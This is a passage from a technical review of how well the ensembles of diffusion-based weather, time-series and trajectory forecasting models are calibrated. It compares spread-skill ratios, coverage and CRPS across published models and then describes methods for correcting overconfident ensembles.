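The ratios for Andrae and colleagues' models are for geopotential at 500 hPa. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the teams chose different variables and calculated the ratio in slightly different ways. For example, Andrae and colleagues take the square root for each date before averaging over dates, unlike Price and colleagues. This difference should matter little for global forecasts, because their total error is similar from day to day.

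Ensemble size doesn't explain the pattern. Andrae and colleagues' 50-member ensembles range from 0.59 to 0.86 on day 5, so a large ensemble can be as overconfident as a small one.

The amount of training data fits the pattern better. GenCast's developers used 40 years of global data, and Andrae and colleagues used 37. HRRRCast was trained on three years of regional data and StormCast on three and a half. A short record contains few examples of each kind of storm, which makes it harder to learn how widely outcomes can vary. But direct jumps gave a ratio of 0.59 with 37 years of data, so a long record is not enough for good calibration.

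The under-dispersed regional models also take a single global forecast as input, and that forecast has errors. In the Swiss rainfall downscaler described earlier, the ratio at least doubled when each member had its own driving forecast. GenCast covers the whole globe, so it doesn't need another model's forecast at its edges.

Lead time may be the most important difference. Suppose a model ignored today's weather and returned random days from the same season in past years. Its spread and the error of its mean would both match the usual range of weather, so it would have a ratio of 1 and a flat rank histogram without forecasting anything. As lead time grows, today's weather becomes less informative and a good forecast approaches this case, so a model can get a ratio near 1 just by producing realistic weather. This may partly explain why the ratios of Andrae and colleagues' step-by-step models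 rise between day 5 and day 10.

Calibration is harder for a regional model forecasting six hours ahead, because its ensemble has to represent small errors in the starting state and the exact timing of individual storms, and its spread can't rely on the natural variety of the season's weather. Errors in the truth data also make the measurements less reliable at the shortest lead times. For global models, lead times of about two to five days are probably the most informative. In that range GenCast's ratios are close to 1, while all four of Andrae and colleagues' methods still produced clearly overconfident forecasts of geopotential on day 5.

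## Does the spread between seeds work as uncertainty outside weather forecasting?

Diffusion models also forecast electricity demand, traffic, exchange rates and the paths of pedestrians, and changing the seed changes these forecasts too. The few tests that check how often the truth falls within the range of forecasts from different seeds mostly find the range too narrow. Many other tests report only the error of a point forecast, the CRPS, or the error of the best forecast in a set.

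### From many samples to one forecast

Later work on diffusion forecasts of time series, meaning values recorded at regular intervals, followed two models from 2021. TimeGrad summarises the past with a recurrent network, generates the next values by diffusion and feeds them back in to generate the ones after. CSDI treats the future as missing data and fills in the whole forecast window at once, so errors don't build up from step to step. Their developers drew many samples from the same history, typically 100, and scored them with the CRPS. Researchers who need a single forecast usually take the median of the samples.

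Later work often prioritized the point forecast. TimeDiff (2023) guides its denoiser with a rough forecast from a simple autoregressive model, and researchers have judged it mainly on squared error. Comparing models by squared error can mislead when it uses a single draw. In *Series-to-Series Diffusion Bridge Model*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) scored single draws from diffusion models on ETTh1, a set of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. Over a 96-hour forecast, CSDI had a squared error of 0.744 and TMDM, a 2024 diffusion model, had 0.711, while RLinear, a simple linear model, had 0.366.

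As the first section showed, a calibrated draw has twice the squared error of the best mean forecast. If RLinear is close to that best mean, randomness alone could explain almost all of the gap. But on ETTh2, which has data from another electrical transformer, CSDI's error was nearly four times RLinear's (1.017 against 0.262), which is too large a difference for randomness alone to explain.

### Bridge models with the noise set to zero

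Yang and colleagues wanted a diffusion model that gives good point forecasts, so they removed the randomness. Their model, S2DBM, is a diffusion bridge, which connects two chosen endpoints instead of connecting data to pure noise. One endpoint is the real future y. The other is h, a rough forecast that a linear layer calculates from the history. A state between them is

y_t = a y + (1 − a) h + √(2a(1 − a)) ε,

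where ε is standard noise and a falls from 1 to 0. At a = 0 the noise term disappears and the state is exactly h. The sampler starts there and works back to a forecast in 50 steps.

S2DBM always starts from h, whereas an ordinary deterministic sampler starts from noise that depends on the seed. If the variance of the noise S2DBM adds at each step is also zero, every seed gives the same forecast.

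In the bell-curve example, that forecast is the mean. When the state is h, it holds no information beyond the history, so a perfect denoiser returns the mean m. The sampler then moves to a m + (1 − a) h, which is the centre of the denoiser's training states at that stage, so the denoiser returns m again, and the same happens at every remaining step.

The same trained network can also add fresh noise at each step, and Yang and colleagues drew 100 samples this way. On ETTh1 the samples had a CRPS of 0.382, which looks competitive with 0.385 for TMDM and 0.512 for CSDI. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so the samples can also be compared directly with S2DBM's point forecast.

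| Dataset (96 steps ahead) | Absolute error, zero-variance version | CRPS, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.328 |
| ETTm1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| ETTm2 | 0.249 | 0.247 |
| Weather | 0.210 | 0.209 |

When errors follow a bell curve, a calibrated ensemble has a CRPS 29% below the absolute error of the best point forecast. Here the gain is under 1% everywhere. This is most likely because the samples hardly differ from one another, though a coverage test would be needed to confirm it.

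### Coverage of diffusion forecasts

Ye, Xu and Gui (2025) tested coverage in *Non-stationary Diffusion For Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. They compared their model, NsDiff, with five other diffusion models on nine datasets, using 100 samples per forecast. They measured the quantile interval coverage error (QICE), which in its standard form divides each forecast distribution into ten intervals that should each contain 10% of outcomes. QICE is the average gap, in percentage points, between the actual share of outcomes in each interval and 10%.

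QICE limits how bad the coverage can be, but it doesn't show whether a forecast is too narrow or too wide. The table gives the worst case, in which every surplus outcome falls in the two outermost intervals and the share of outcomes in the central 80% interval is 80% minus five times the QICE.

| Model | ETTh1: CRPS | ETTh1: QICE | ETTh1: lowest possible coverage of the 80% interval | Traffic: CRPS | Traffic: QICE | Traffic: lowest possible coverage |
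|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGrad | 0.606 | 6.7 | 46% | 0.407 | 4.6 | 57% |
| CSDI | 0.492 | 3.1 | 64% | 1.418 | 13.6 | 12% |
| TimeDiff | 0.465 | 14.9 | 5% | 0.771 | 15.4 | 3% |
| DiffusionTS | 0.603 | 6.4 | 48% | 0.668 | 6.0 | 50% |
| TMDM | 0.452 | 2.8 | 66% | 0.557 | 10.7 | 27% |
| NsDiff | 0.392 | 1.5 | 73% | 0.378 | 3.6 | 62% |

An ensemble with no spread would have a QICE of about 16 if its errors fell equally on both sides. TimeDiff's QICE is near that, so its 100 samples are almost a point forecast. A very wide ensemble could also score near 16, but its CRPS would be far worse than TimeDiff's 0.465. If the errors followed a bell curve, TimeDiff's spread on ETTh1 would be about 5% of the correct spread.

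TimeDiff nevertheless beat CSDI on CRPS there, and by more on ETTh2 (0.471 against 0.647). Choosing by CRPS would have favored TimeDiff, even though its 80% interval contains about one outcome in 20. An accurate point forecast can easily have a better CRPS than a less accurate model with a well-calibrated spread.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with weighted quantile loss, a common substitute for the CRPS. On blood-glucose data, this loss ranked ARIMA, a classical linear method, as the best calibrated model, but a direct measure of calibration did not.

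CRPS tables are therefore better evidence of overall quality than of calibration. The *ProbTS* benchmark (2023) covers both point and distributional forecasts. In *Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting*, Omari, Khoury and Schuster (2026) compared models by scoring 100 sampled paths per forecast on eight datasets, four of which appear below. DeepAR is a recurrent network that predicts a probability distribution at each step. TSDiff is a diffusion model. TSFlow uses flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data.

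| Model | Electricity | Exchange rates | Solar power | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.344 | 0.008 | 0.558 | 0.486 |
| DeepAR | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.429 | 0.103 |
| CSDI | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.360 | 0.152 |
| TSDiff | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.402 | 0.099 |
| TSFlow | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.344 | 0.082 |

The two diffusion models are about as good as DeepAR overall, and on exchange rates ARIMA ties with the best.

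### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from many kinds of series and then forecasts new ones without retraining. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations from energy, traffic, finance, sales and other fields. The researchers measured the share of outcomes that fell below each of nine forecast quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and compared it with the quantile's percentage. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, which is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 0.5.

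| Models | How they produce uncertainty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai (five versions) | 100 samples from an explicit distribution | 0.048 to 0.054 |
| Chronos-Bolt (two versions), TiRex, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles predicted directly | 0.050 to 0.074 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities for ranges of values | 0.063 |
| Chronos-T5 (two versions) | 100 samples, generated value by value | 0.10 |
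| Sundial | 100 samples by flow matching | 0.147 |

Sundial was the only diffusion or flow model in the test. Its 80% interval contained the outcome only 40% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, its spread was about 0.41 times the correct one, close to the 0.43 of the rain model in the previous section. The Moirai models also use 100 samples and are among the best calibrated, so sampling itself isn't the cause. The more likely cause is the distribution Sundial learned or the way its sampler draws from it. Results from one model can't show that flow and diffusion models are generally worse calibrated.

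Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models that predict quantiles directly and found calibration errors near or below 0.05 on five of six datasets. The exception was monthly patent counts, where every method did badly.

Overconfidence also occurs outside generative models. DeepNPTS, a neural forecaster that doesn't use diffusion, had 95% intervals that contained the outcome only 66% of the time, according to *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026). The misses also came in clusters, and in the worst 10% of forecast windows the intervals missed the outcome at every step.

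Averages over many steps and situations hide calibration errors here, as they do in weather forecasting. In the test of 14 models, the calibration error was 40% larger on average when the researchers measured it separately for each step ahead. Moirai-Small looked well calibrated overall on air-pollution data, but when it predicted a pollution peak, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Sundial's errors depended less on the predicted value, and its intervals seem to be too narrow nearly everywhere.

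### Path prediction and the best of K

Developers of automated vehicles use models to predict where pedestrians and other cars may go. These models usually produce K possible paths, and the standard scores use only the path closest to the real one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and real positions over the whole path, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end. minADE and minFDE are the smallest of these errors among the K paths. *Diffusion^2* (2025), for example, draws 20 paths from a diffusion model and reports the minimum.

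*Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that this scoring lets researchers compare models that give one path with models that give several. But it amounts to choosing the seed after seeing the outcome, and in the earlier rain example that made a forecast look far better than it was.

Suppose 10% of pedestrians at a kerb step into the road and the rest walk on, and the two paths end 4 metres apart. A model draws 20 paths for each pedestrian.

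| Model's probability of stepping out | Average minFDE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 cm | 0.10 |
| 10% (correct) | 4.9 cm | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.03 cm | 0.13 |
| 50% | Under 0.001 cm | 0.25 |

minFDE penalizes the correct model when a pedestrian steps out and none of its 20 paths shows it, which happens in 1.2% of all cases. A model that gives even odds almost never misses what happens. The best minFDE comes from forecasting a 47% chance that the pedestrian steps out, nearly five times the true value, yet the Brier score ranks the correct model first. With K = 5 paths, the best probability is 37%, so the forecast that scores best on minFDE depends on the number of paths the benchmark allows as well as on how pedestrians behave.

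The same happens when outcomes vary continuously. If a model draws K end points with probability density f, the distance from the real end point to the nearest draw is about 1/(2√(Kf)) when K is large. The average of this distance over the true density p is smallest when f is proportional to p^(2/3). If p is a bell curve in two dimensions, that forecast has 22% too much spread, and even one with 50% too much scores better than a calibrated forecast.

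A good minADE or minFDE therefore shows that some path came close to the truth, but not that the shares of paths match the true probabilities. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) notes that several papers have questioned best-of-K scoring, and *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) lists alternatives, including the likelihood the model assigns to the real path. *AeroCast* (2026), which predicts the flight of aerial obstacles, reports the CRPS and a calibration error alongside best-of-5 errors.

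*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) points out that many current path predictors output a fixed set of K paths or a separate distribution for each time step, rather than random draws of whole paths. If two of six fixed paths enter the road, that doesn't mean the chance of entering it is one in three. With a diffusion model, the share of draws that enter the road does estimate that probability, though the usual scores don't test the estimate.

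### A fluid test with coverage and rank histograms

The test most like a weather evaluation comes from fluid dynamics. In *Uncertainty-Aware Spatiotemporal Super-Resolution Data Assimilation with Diffusion Models*, Ayapilla, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) simulated an unstable ocean jet at very high resolution and used the result as the truth. Their diffusion model, DiffSRDA, reconstructed the detailed flow from a short, coarse forecast and sparse, noisy observations. They made an ensemble by running the sampler 100 times on the same inputs, each time with new starting noise.

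They compared it with an ensemble Kalman filter that also had 100 members, all at high resolution. This standard method runs many copies of the physics model and uses the differences between them to calculate how far each observation should change the estimate.

The DiffSRDA and filter ensembles were both overconfident. Their ratios of spread to error were well below 1 for most of the simulation, their rank histograms were strongly U-shaped, and their 50%, 80% and 90% intervals all contained the truth too rarely. DiffSRDA had higher coverage than the filter and a slightly less U-shaped histogram. Its ensemble mean was less accurate, which lowers coverage, but its wider spread raised coverage by more. Its spread was largest in the same places as the filter's, around sharp gradients in the flow.

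Ayapilla and colleagues also varied the number of reruns. The coverage of the 90% interval rose quickly, passed the filter's coverage at about 10 members and levelled off at about 30, still below 90%. Some of the early rise would happen with any model, because even the full range of ten members from a perfect model contains the truth only 82% of the time. Beyond about 30 members, more seeds made the coverage estimate more stable but didn't bring the coverage up to 90%.

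The sampler may be part of the reason the spread was narrow. DiffSRDA used 5 denoising steps instead of 1,000 because the average error was about the same, but that comparison doesn't show whether the spread was also the same. In the earlier bell-curve example, a stochastic sampler with five steps lost 38% of the spread, although it used a different schedule.

### What differs from weather

The basic results about seeds also hold outside weather forecasting because they don't depend on the atmosphere. A single draw has more squared error than the mean, ensemble members that share an input also share its errors, and extra seeds only reduce sampling noise. But three features of these other problems change how hard calibration is and how useful seeds are.

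Training records are often much shorter than GenCast's 40 years. The influenza dataset that Ye and colleagues used has 966 weekly values, and their model trained on 70% of them, or about 13 years. For ETTh1, the training period was 12 months, which covered each season only once, so the model could not learn how much one winter differs from another. Foundation models avoid this problem by training on many series, but the series they forecast may be unlike any of those.

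Conditions also change between the training and test periods. The variance in the influenza data was up to 8 times as high in the test period, and in at least one of the 862 traffic series it was 182 times as high. A long-range weather forecast can be based on the season's usual range, but an exchange rate has no stable normal range.

Ye and colleagues designed NsDiff for this problem. TMDM starts its sampler from a point forecast plus noise of fixed size, while NsDiff scales the noise to a variance that a second network predicts from recent data. In an artificial series whose spread grew tenfold, this cut the QICE from 4.5 to 1.0 but improved the CRPS by only 5%.

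In NsDiff, that variance network largely determines the spread between seeds. With the 20 small noising steps Ye and colleagues describe, about 90% of the outcome's departure from the point forecast remains at the end of the noising process. The sampler therefore starts close to its final distribution, and if the predicted variance is wrong, the denoiser can do little to correct it. NsDiff also predicts a variance for each variable but not the correlations between them (*Conditionally Whitened Generative Models for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, 2025).

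Many targets are a single number, such as tomorrow's demand at noon. A network can predict the quantiles of such a target directly in a single pass, and the foundation-model results suggest that this works at least as well as sampling. The calibration test can also be misleading for these targets. Solar power at night is always zero, so every quantile of a perfect forecast is zero and every outcome counts as covered, which the test measures as a large calibration error.

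Seeds are more useful when a decision depends on several hours together. A battery operator may need the chance that demand stays high for three hours in a row, which separate quantiles for each hour don't give. Omari and colleagues therefore feed quantile forecasts into a diffusion model that generates whole paths. This improved the CRPS on all eight datasets, by up to 35%, but made forecasting 17% to 61% slower. Their CRPS and the foundation models' coverage figures both evaluate each hour separately, so neither shows whether the paths give the right probability of high demand across all three hours.

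## Why are seed ensembles usually too narrow, and what corrects them?

A seed ensemble can be too narrow because the sampler takes too few steps, which reduces spread, or because changing the seed doesn't account for errors in the starting state or the network. Even with an accurate sampler and perfect inputs, training can lead the network to underestimate uncertainty. Developers can address these problems by changing the sampler, the inputs, the finished forecasts or the training objective.

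### One outcome for each day

A weather model's training archive contains each day only once, so the closest possible fit to it would link each day's inputs to the single outcome that followed, with no spread. A network learns realistic spread only because it can't memorise every day and has to treat similar days alike. The closer it comes to memorising them, the more overconfident its forecasts for new days will be.

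The size of the effect can be calculated exactly for linear regression. If a forecaster fits p coefficients to n past cases, and outcomes vary around the true relation with variance 1, the average squared error is 1 − p/n on the fitted cases and 1 + p/n on new outcomes for the same inputs. A forecaster who sets the spread from the errors on the fitted cases therefore gets a spread-skill ratio of √((n − p)/(n + p)), which is 0.90 with ten cases per coefficient and 0.58 with two. Large neural networks don't follow this formula, but they can be too confident for the same reason.

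More training data should help, and HRRRCast is a partial test. Carpenter and colleagues trained the 2026 version on about nine years of data instead of three, and its ensemble was still too narrow for many fields. The new version also had a finer grid, more output variables and a modified loss, so we can't isolate the effect of the additional data.

### Two-stage models

Many generative forecasting systems, including StormCast, work in two stages. An ordinary network makes a prediction, and a diffusion model then learns the residuals, the differences between that prediction and the real outcome. The diffusion model's task is easier because the first stage has already explained most of the variation.

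The weakness is that the diffusion model learns from residuals on data the first network has already fitted, which are smaller than the residuals it will have to represent later. Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, call the average squared size of the residuals their energy. If the second stage reproduces its training residuals perfectly and they average zero for any given input, the spread-skill ratio is

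√(energy in training / energy on new data).

For a model that turns coarse ERA5 winds into detailed HRRR winds over the northeastern United States, the energy was 0.55 in training and 4.29 on new data, so the formula predicts a ratio of 0.36. The two-stage model tested had a ratio of 0.32.

Some of the extra error may come from a change in the HRRR rather than from overfitting. The training data came from 2018 to 2020 and the test data from 2021, and the US weather service introduced a new version of the HRRR in December 2020.

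The tested model follows CorrDiff, an NVIDIA downscaling system. The original CorrDiff paper, *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (2023), reports that a 32-member ensemble had too little spread for most variables, with outcomes often falling outside the range of the members. ArchesWeatherGen, a global model with a similar design, uses flow matching to turn a deterministic network's forecasts into realistic weather states (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, *ArchesWeatherGen*, 2026). According to Kim and colleagues, the ArchesWeatherGen team linked the model's under-dispersion to overfitting of the deterministic network.

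ReMatch, Kim and colleagues' remedy, holds back a year of data from the first network. It then replaces each training residual with a weighted mix of residuals from the held-out year, chosen for similar size and large-scale weather. This raised the training energy from 0.55 to 2.19. The table compares 12-member ensembles on 600 test cases.

| Method | Spread-skill ratio | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
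| Diffusion in one stage | 0.64 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| CorrDiff | 0.32 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| CorrDiff with fine-tuning adapted from ArchesWeatherGen | 0.65 | 2.02 | 1.14 |
| CorrDiff with an uncertainty estimate as an extra input | 0.87 | 1.86 | 1.15 |
| ReMatch, same type of first network | 0.63 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| ReMatch, stronger first network | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.10 |

The one-stage diffusion model had twice CorrDiff's ratio on the same data, so the two-stage design probably caused much of the narrowness. But the one-stage model was also overconfident, and ReMatch only brought the two-stage design to about the one-stage model's level. The method with the best ratio did not have the best CRPS, because its forecasts were less accurate than those of the stronger ReMatch version.

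### Trained on one step, run for thirty

Price and colleagues trained GenCast on single 12-hour steps and never gave it its own forecasts as inputs, but a 15-day forecast requires it to use its own output as input 29 times. A small error in one step can leave the one-step ensemble calibrated and still make the 15-day ensemble too narrow.

Suppose a temperature anomaly shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step and then gains random noise with a variance of 1. A network learns a factor of 0.85 instead. The network's one-step squared error is only 1.3% above the minimum, and if it learns slightly larger noise to match, its one-step spread-skill ratio is exactly 1. After many steps, its members have a variance of 3.65 while the real anomalies have a variance of 5.26, so the spread-skill ratio falls to 0.83. Training on one step barely penalises this mistake, whereas training on long forecasts would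 penalise it more heavily.

Training a diffusion model on several forecast steps takes a lot of computation. With GenCast's sampler, an eight-step forecast takes 312 denoiser calls, and training would have to track how each call affects the final error. A model that makes each step in one pass needs 16 calls to produce eight-step forecasts for two members.

The computation this requires led one group to abandon the approach. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) first combined a deterministic network with a flow-matching model for the residuals. The flow model added strong noise from step to step, which overrode the slow climate signal that the deterministic network had learned. Multi-step training to correct this would have taken too much computation, and an attempt to distil the flow model into a faster one failed, so the group switched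 to a network trained directly on the energy score. Swift suggests that a compromise is possible. According to *Tyche* (2026), its developers turned a diffusion-type model into a single-step one and then fine-tuned it over several forecast steps with the CRPS.

Single-step training doesn't always produce a narrow ensemble, since GenCast's ratios are close to 1 beyond the first few days. But this training doesn't ensure long-range calibration, so developers have to check for it.

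### Guidance and compression

Image generators often use classifier-free guidance to make pictures match a prompt more closely. The network learns to denoise both with and without the inputs c, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

D_w = D(x; s) + w (D(x; s, c) − D(x; s)).

A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary forecast. Larger weights push samples towards states that fit the inputs especially well, but make the samples less varied.

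In the bell-curve example, the sampler's equation with guidance has an exact solution. If the usual range of weather has a standard deviation of 1 and the correct forecast spread is r, a guidance weight of w produces a spread of r^w. With w = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the spread is 0.35, or 71% of the correct value. With r = 0.9, as in a long-range forecast, it is 95% of the correct value. Guidance therefore does the most harm when the correct spread is already small. It also pushes the forecast mean too far from normal.

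Kim and colleagues got a ratio of 0.32 from CorrDiff without guidance and 0.34 with it, so guidance did not cause that model's narrow spread. GenCast's published sampler settings don't include guidance either. Guidance can also be used to control spread. *DEF* (Millard, Carr and colleagues, 2025) uses a guided diffusion model to perturb the starting state of a deterministic forecasting network. Lower guidance produces more varied starting states, and so a wider ensemble.

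Compression can also reduce spread. Some diffusion models work on a compressed version of the data, and a second network expands the result to full size. If compression discards unpredictable fine detail and the second network doesn't restore it, every ensemble member lacks detail that the real outcome has. Suppose the lost detail accounts for 2% of a field's usual variance. When the forecast error variance is 5% of the usual variance, the ensemble can represent only 3%, so the ratio of spread to error is √(0.03/0.05), or 0.77. When the error variance reaches 50%, the ratio is 0.98. Developers can measure this loss without making forecasts by compressing and expanding real weather maps and checking how much of their variance remains.

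### More noise in the sampler

The simplest corrections don't change the trained network. GenCast adds extra noise through a "churn" setting of 2.5 and an inflation factor of 1.05, which by the earlier estimate widen the forecast distribution by about 5% at each step. Karras and colleagues, who introduced both settings, suggested that inflation compensates for denoisers that remove slightly too much noise. In a linear model like the temperature example, 5% more noise at every step makes the ensemble 5% wider at every lead time, so these settings could not correct a ratio of 0.6.

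With a deterministic sampler, developers can scale the starting noise instead. In the bell-curve example, multiplying it by 1.1 makes the ensemble exactly 10% wider. If a single noise value decides whether an event happens, the same scaling raises a 30% probability to 31.7%, a 10% probability to 12.2% and a 1% probability to 1.7%, so the relative increase is larger for rarer events. This improves the forecast if the model gave rare events too little probability and worsens it if their probabilities were already right.

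*Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment* (2026) tested noise scaling on a model that adds detail to wind maps. With ordinary noise, the ensemble's spread was smaller than its error for every variable. Multiplying the noise by 1.1 substantially improved calibration without retraining. Larger factors made the ensemble too wide and individual maps less physically plausible.

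Scaling the input noise doesn't work for every model. ArchesWeatherGen's developers used it, but a later study, *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026), dropped it because it didn't make the members more diverse across all variables. A single scaling factor applies to every variable, so it can't widen the spread of rainfall forecasts without also affecting temperature.

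### More variety in the inputs

If the seeds omit uncertainty about the inputs, a forecaster can vary the inputs as well. GenCast perturbs its starting states, and the Swiss rainfall study uses separate driving forecasts.

Using time-shifted GFS forecasts, as HRRRCast does, takes less compute. After the first 12 hours, the shift grows by an hour every 12 hours. If a weather front moves at 50 km an hour, a one-hour shift places it 50 km away. This represents errors in the front's timing but not its strength, and it can't widen the ensemble in the first 12 hours, when a regional forecast is often most useful. Carpenter and colleagues don't report the effect of the shifts alone.

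The HRRRCast ensemble as a whole remained too narrow for rain. From late July to early October 2026, Carpenter and colleagues compared its three-hour rainfall forecasts with those of HREF, the US operational ensemble of several physics-based regional models. HRRRCast's spread was far smaller than its error, while HREF's was larger than its error. HRRRCast still had the lower average error (1.63 against 1.79) and the better CRPS.

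HRRRCast's probabilities were also more reliable than HREF's for the heaviest rain. When HREF gave its highest probabilities of more than 25.4 mm (one inch) in three hours, that much rain fell only about 16% of the time, compared with about 39% when HRRRCast gave its highest. HREF was better calibrated for light and moderate rain. Widening HRRRCast's ensemble until its spread matched its error could therefore improve some probabilities and worsen others.

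### Rescaling the finished ensemble

A forecaster can also stretch the finished ensemble, moving each member x away from the ensemble mean x̄ by a factor α:

x′ = x̄ + α (x − x̄).

Multiplying each member's deviation from the ensemble mean by a constant factor widens the ensemble without changing its mean. The factor is calculated from past forecasts as the square root of the ratio of average squared error to average ensemble variance, so an ensemble with a spread-to-error ratio of 0.6 needs a factor of about 1.7.

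Vogt and Zanna (2026), in *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models*, needed a much larger factor. They trained a diffusion model on simulations from several climate models to estimate upper-ocean oxygen from temperature and salinity. To test it, they left out one climate model at a time and generated 50 oxygen maps for that model. They calculated α separately at each point on the map, using only the errors for the other climate models, and smoothed the values.

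The median factor was about 12. After the correction, the share of true values inside the 96% interval rose from 21% to 87%, and the CRPS improved for 11 of the 14 climate models, with a median improvement of 18%. The average ratio of spread to error became 1.0, but for individual climate models it ranged from 0.2 to 2.7. Some of that range is due to chance, since each climate model provides only one pattern of errors. Vogt and Zanna warn against reading the corrected spread as the uncertainty for any particular climate model.

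A factor of 12 means the seeds supplied less than 1% of the variance needed. The diffusion model may have learned the oxygen patterns of the climate models it trained on, but running different seeds couldn't show how a new climate model would differ. The corrected ensemble takes the size of its spread from past errors and only the pattern from the seeds.

Stretching can also give the wrong spread on particular days. Suppose the true forecast variance is 1 on settled days and 4 on unsettled ones, and the ensemble omits a source of uncertainty that contributes 0.5 on both. The ensemble's variances are then 0.5 and 3.5. Stretching multiplies both by the same number, but correcting them requires adding 0.5 to each.

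| Ensemble | Variance, settled days | Variance, unsettled days | 90% interval coverage, settled | 90% interval coverage, unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 3.5 | 76% | 88% |
| Stretched | 0.625 | 4.375 | 81% | 91% |
| With 0.5 added | 1 | 4 | 90% | 90% |

### Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression

Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, which Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues introduced for weather ensembles in 2005, can make both kinds of adjustment. It replaces the ensemble at each place with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

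mean = a + b x̄, variance = c + d S²,

where x̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the members. "Nonhomogeneous" means that the variance can differ from day to day. The forecaster chooses the four coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS on past forecasts. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score has an exact formula:

CRPS = σ [z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

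where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. In the example above, the best coefficients are a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 1, which recover the true variances on both kinds of day.

The coefficients a and b also correct biases, including forecasts that depart too far from normal, as in Dirkson and Buehner's example. If the spread doesn't help predict which days are uncertain, the fitted d is close to zero and every day gets nearly the same variance. Rain needs a different distribution because it can't be negative and is often exactly zero.

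The method corrects each place separately, so it produces no maps. To restore them, a forecaster can draw one value per member from each corrected distribution and assign the values in the order of the members' original forecasts, which is called ensemble copula coupling. If three members forecast 14, 16 and 15 degrees for a town and the corrected values are 12, 15 and 18, the members receive 12, 18 and 15. When this is done in every town, a member that was relatively warm across a region stays relatively warm. The maps also keep any unrealistic relationships between places in the original ensemble.

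### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals without assuming a bell curve. A simple version for a 90% interval works as follows:

1. Collect n past forecasts that played no part in training the model.
2. For each, divide the distance between the outcome and the ensemble mean by the ensemble's spread.
3. Sort these values and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
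4. For a new forecast, use the interval from x̄ − qS to x̄ + qS, where S is the new ensemble's spread.

With 99 past forecasts, q is the 90th smallest value. If the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, the interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, but its intervals will be wide. For any particular set of 99 past forecasts, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past cases, so forecasting extremes requires a long record.

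Weather only approximately meets the exchangeability condition, because seasons differ, the climate is warming, and neighbouring days resemble each other. The guarantee also holds only on average over all situations, so an interval can be too narrow on stormy days and too wide on calm ones. Conformal prediction gives an interval for a quantity chosen in advance, but it doesn't provide the new ensemble members that a flood model or a power-grid simulation might need.

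All these corrections need past forecasts from outside the training period. The network's errors are smaller on the years it was trained on than on new data, so a correction based on those years would leave the ensemble overconfident. Running ten GenCast members a day for one past year, at 8 minutes per forecast, would take about 490 chip-hours.

### Training on the CRPS

FGN, the single-pass model from Google DeepMind, learns its spread directly from the score that forecasters use to judge it. Alet and colleagues run the network twice on the same inputs with different noise, producing two forecasts x₁ and x₂, and minimise the fair CRPS at each location:

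½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|.

The last term rewards the two forecasts for differing, so the network has a reason to use its noise.

FGN feeds its 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network. Diffusion models use similar layers to input the current noise level. Each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million parameters, compared with GenCast's 57 million.

On forecasts for 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than an operational version of GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average and up to 18%. Its spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at all lead times, while GenCast's was slightly worse over the first five to seven days. FGN's ensemble mean also had a 5.8% lower RMSE on average. CRPS is proportional to error when ensembles are equally well calibrated, so most of FGN's gain probably came from more accurate forecasts, not from better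 spread.

FGN also did better on tests of the relationships between places and between variables. Its CRPS was 8.7% better for area averages, 7.5% better for area maxima and 4.8% better for wind speed.

These results come from the new training method together with larger networks, four networks instead of one, and 6-hour steps instead of 12-hour ones. To separate the effects of these changes, Alet and colleagues trained one network with GenCast's size and time step.

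| Version of FGN | Share of targets where it matched or beat GenCast | Average CRPS improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One network of GenCast's size, trained on single steps | 91% | 2.7% |
| The same network, then trained on up to 8 steps | At least 99% | 4% |
| Four larger networks, 6-hour steps | 99.9% | 6.5% |

Changing the training method was therefore enough to beat GenCast, but it accounts for less than half of the total gain. Multi-step training also made the forecasts more stable. About 0.1% of the single-step version's 15-day forecasts developed unrealistic patterns, and none were found after multi-step training.

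### CRPS training compared with diffusion

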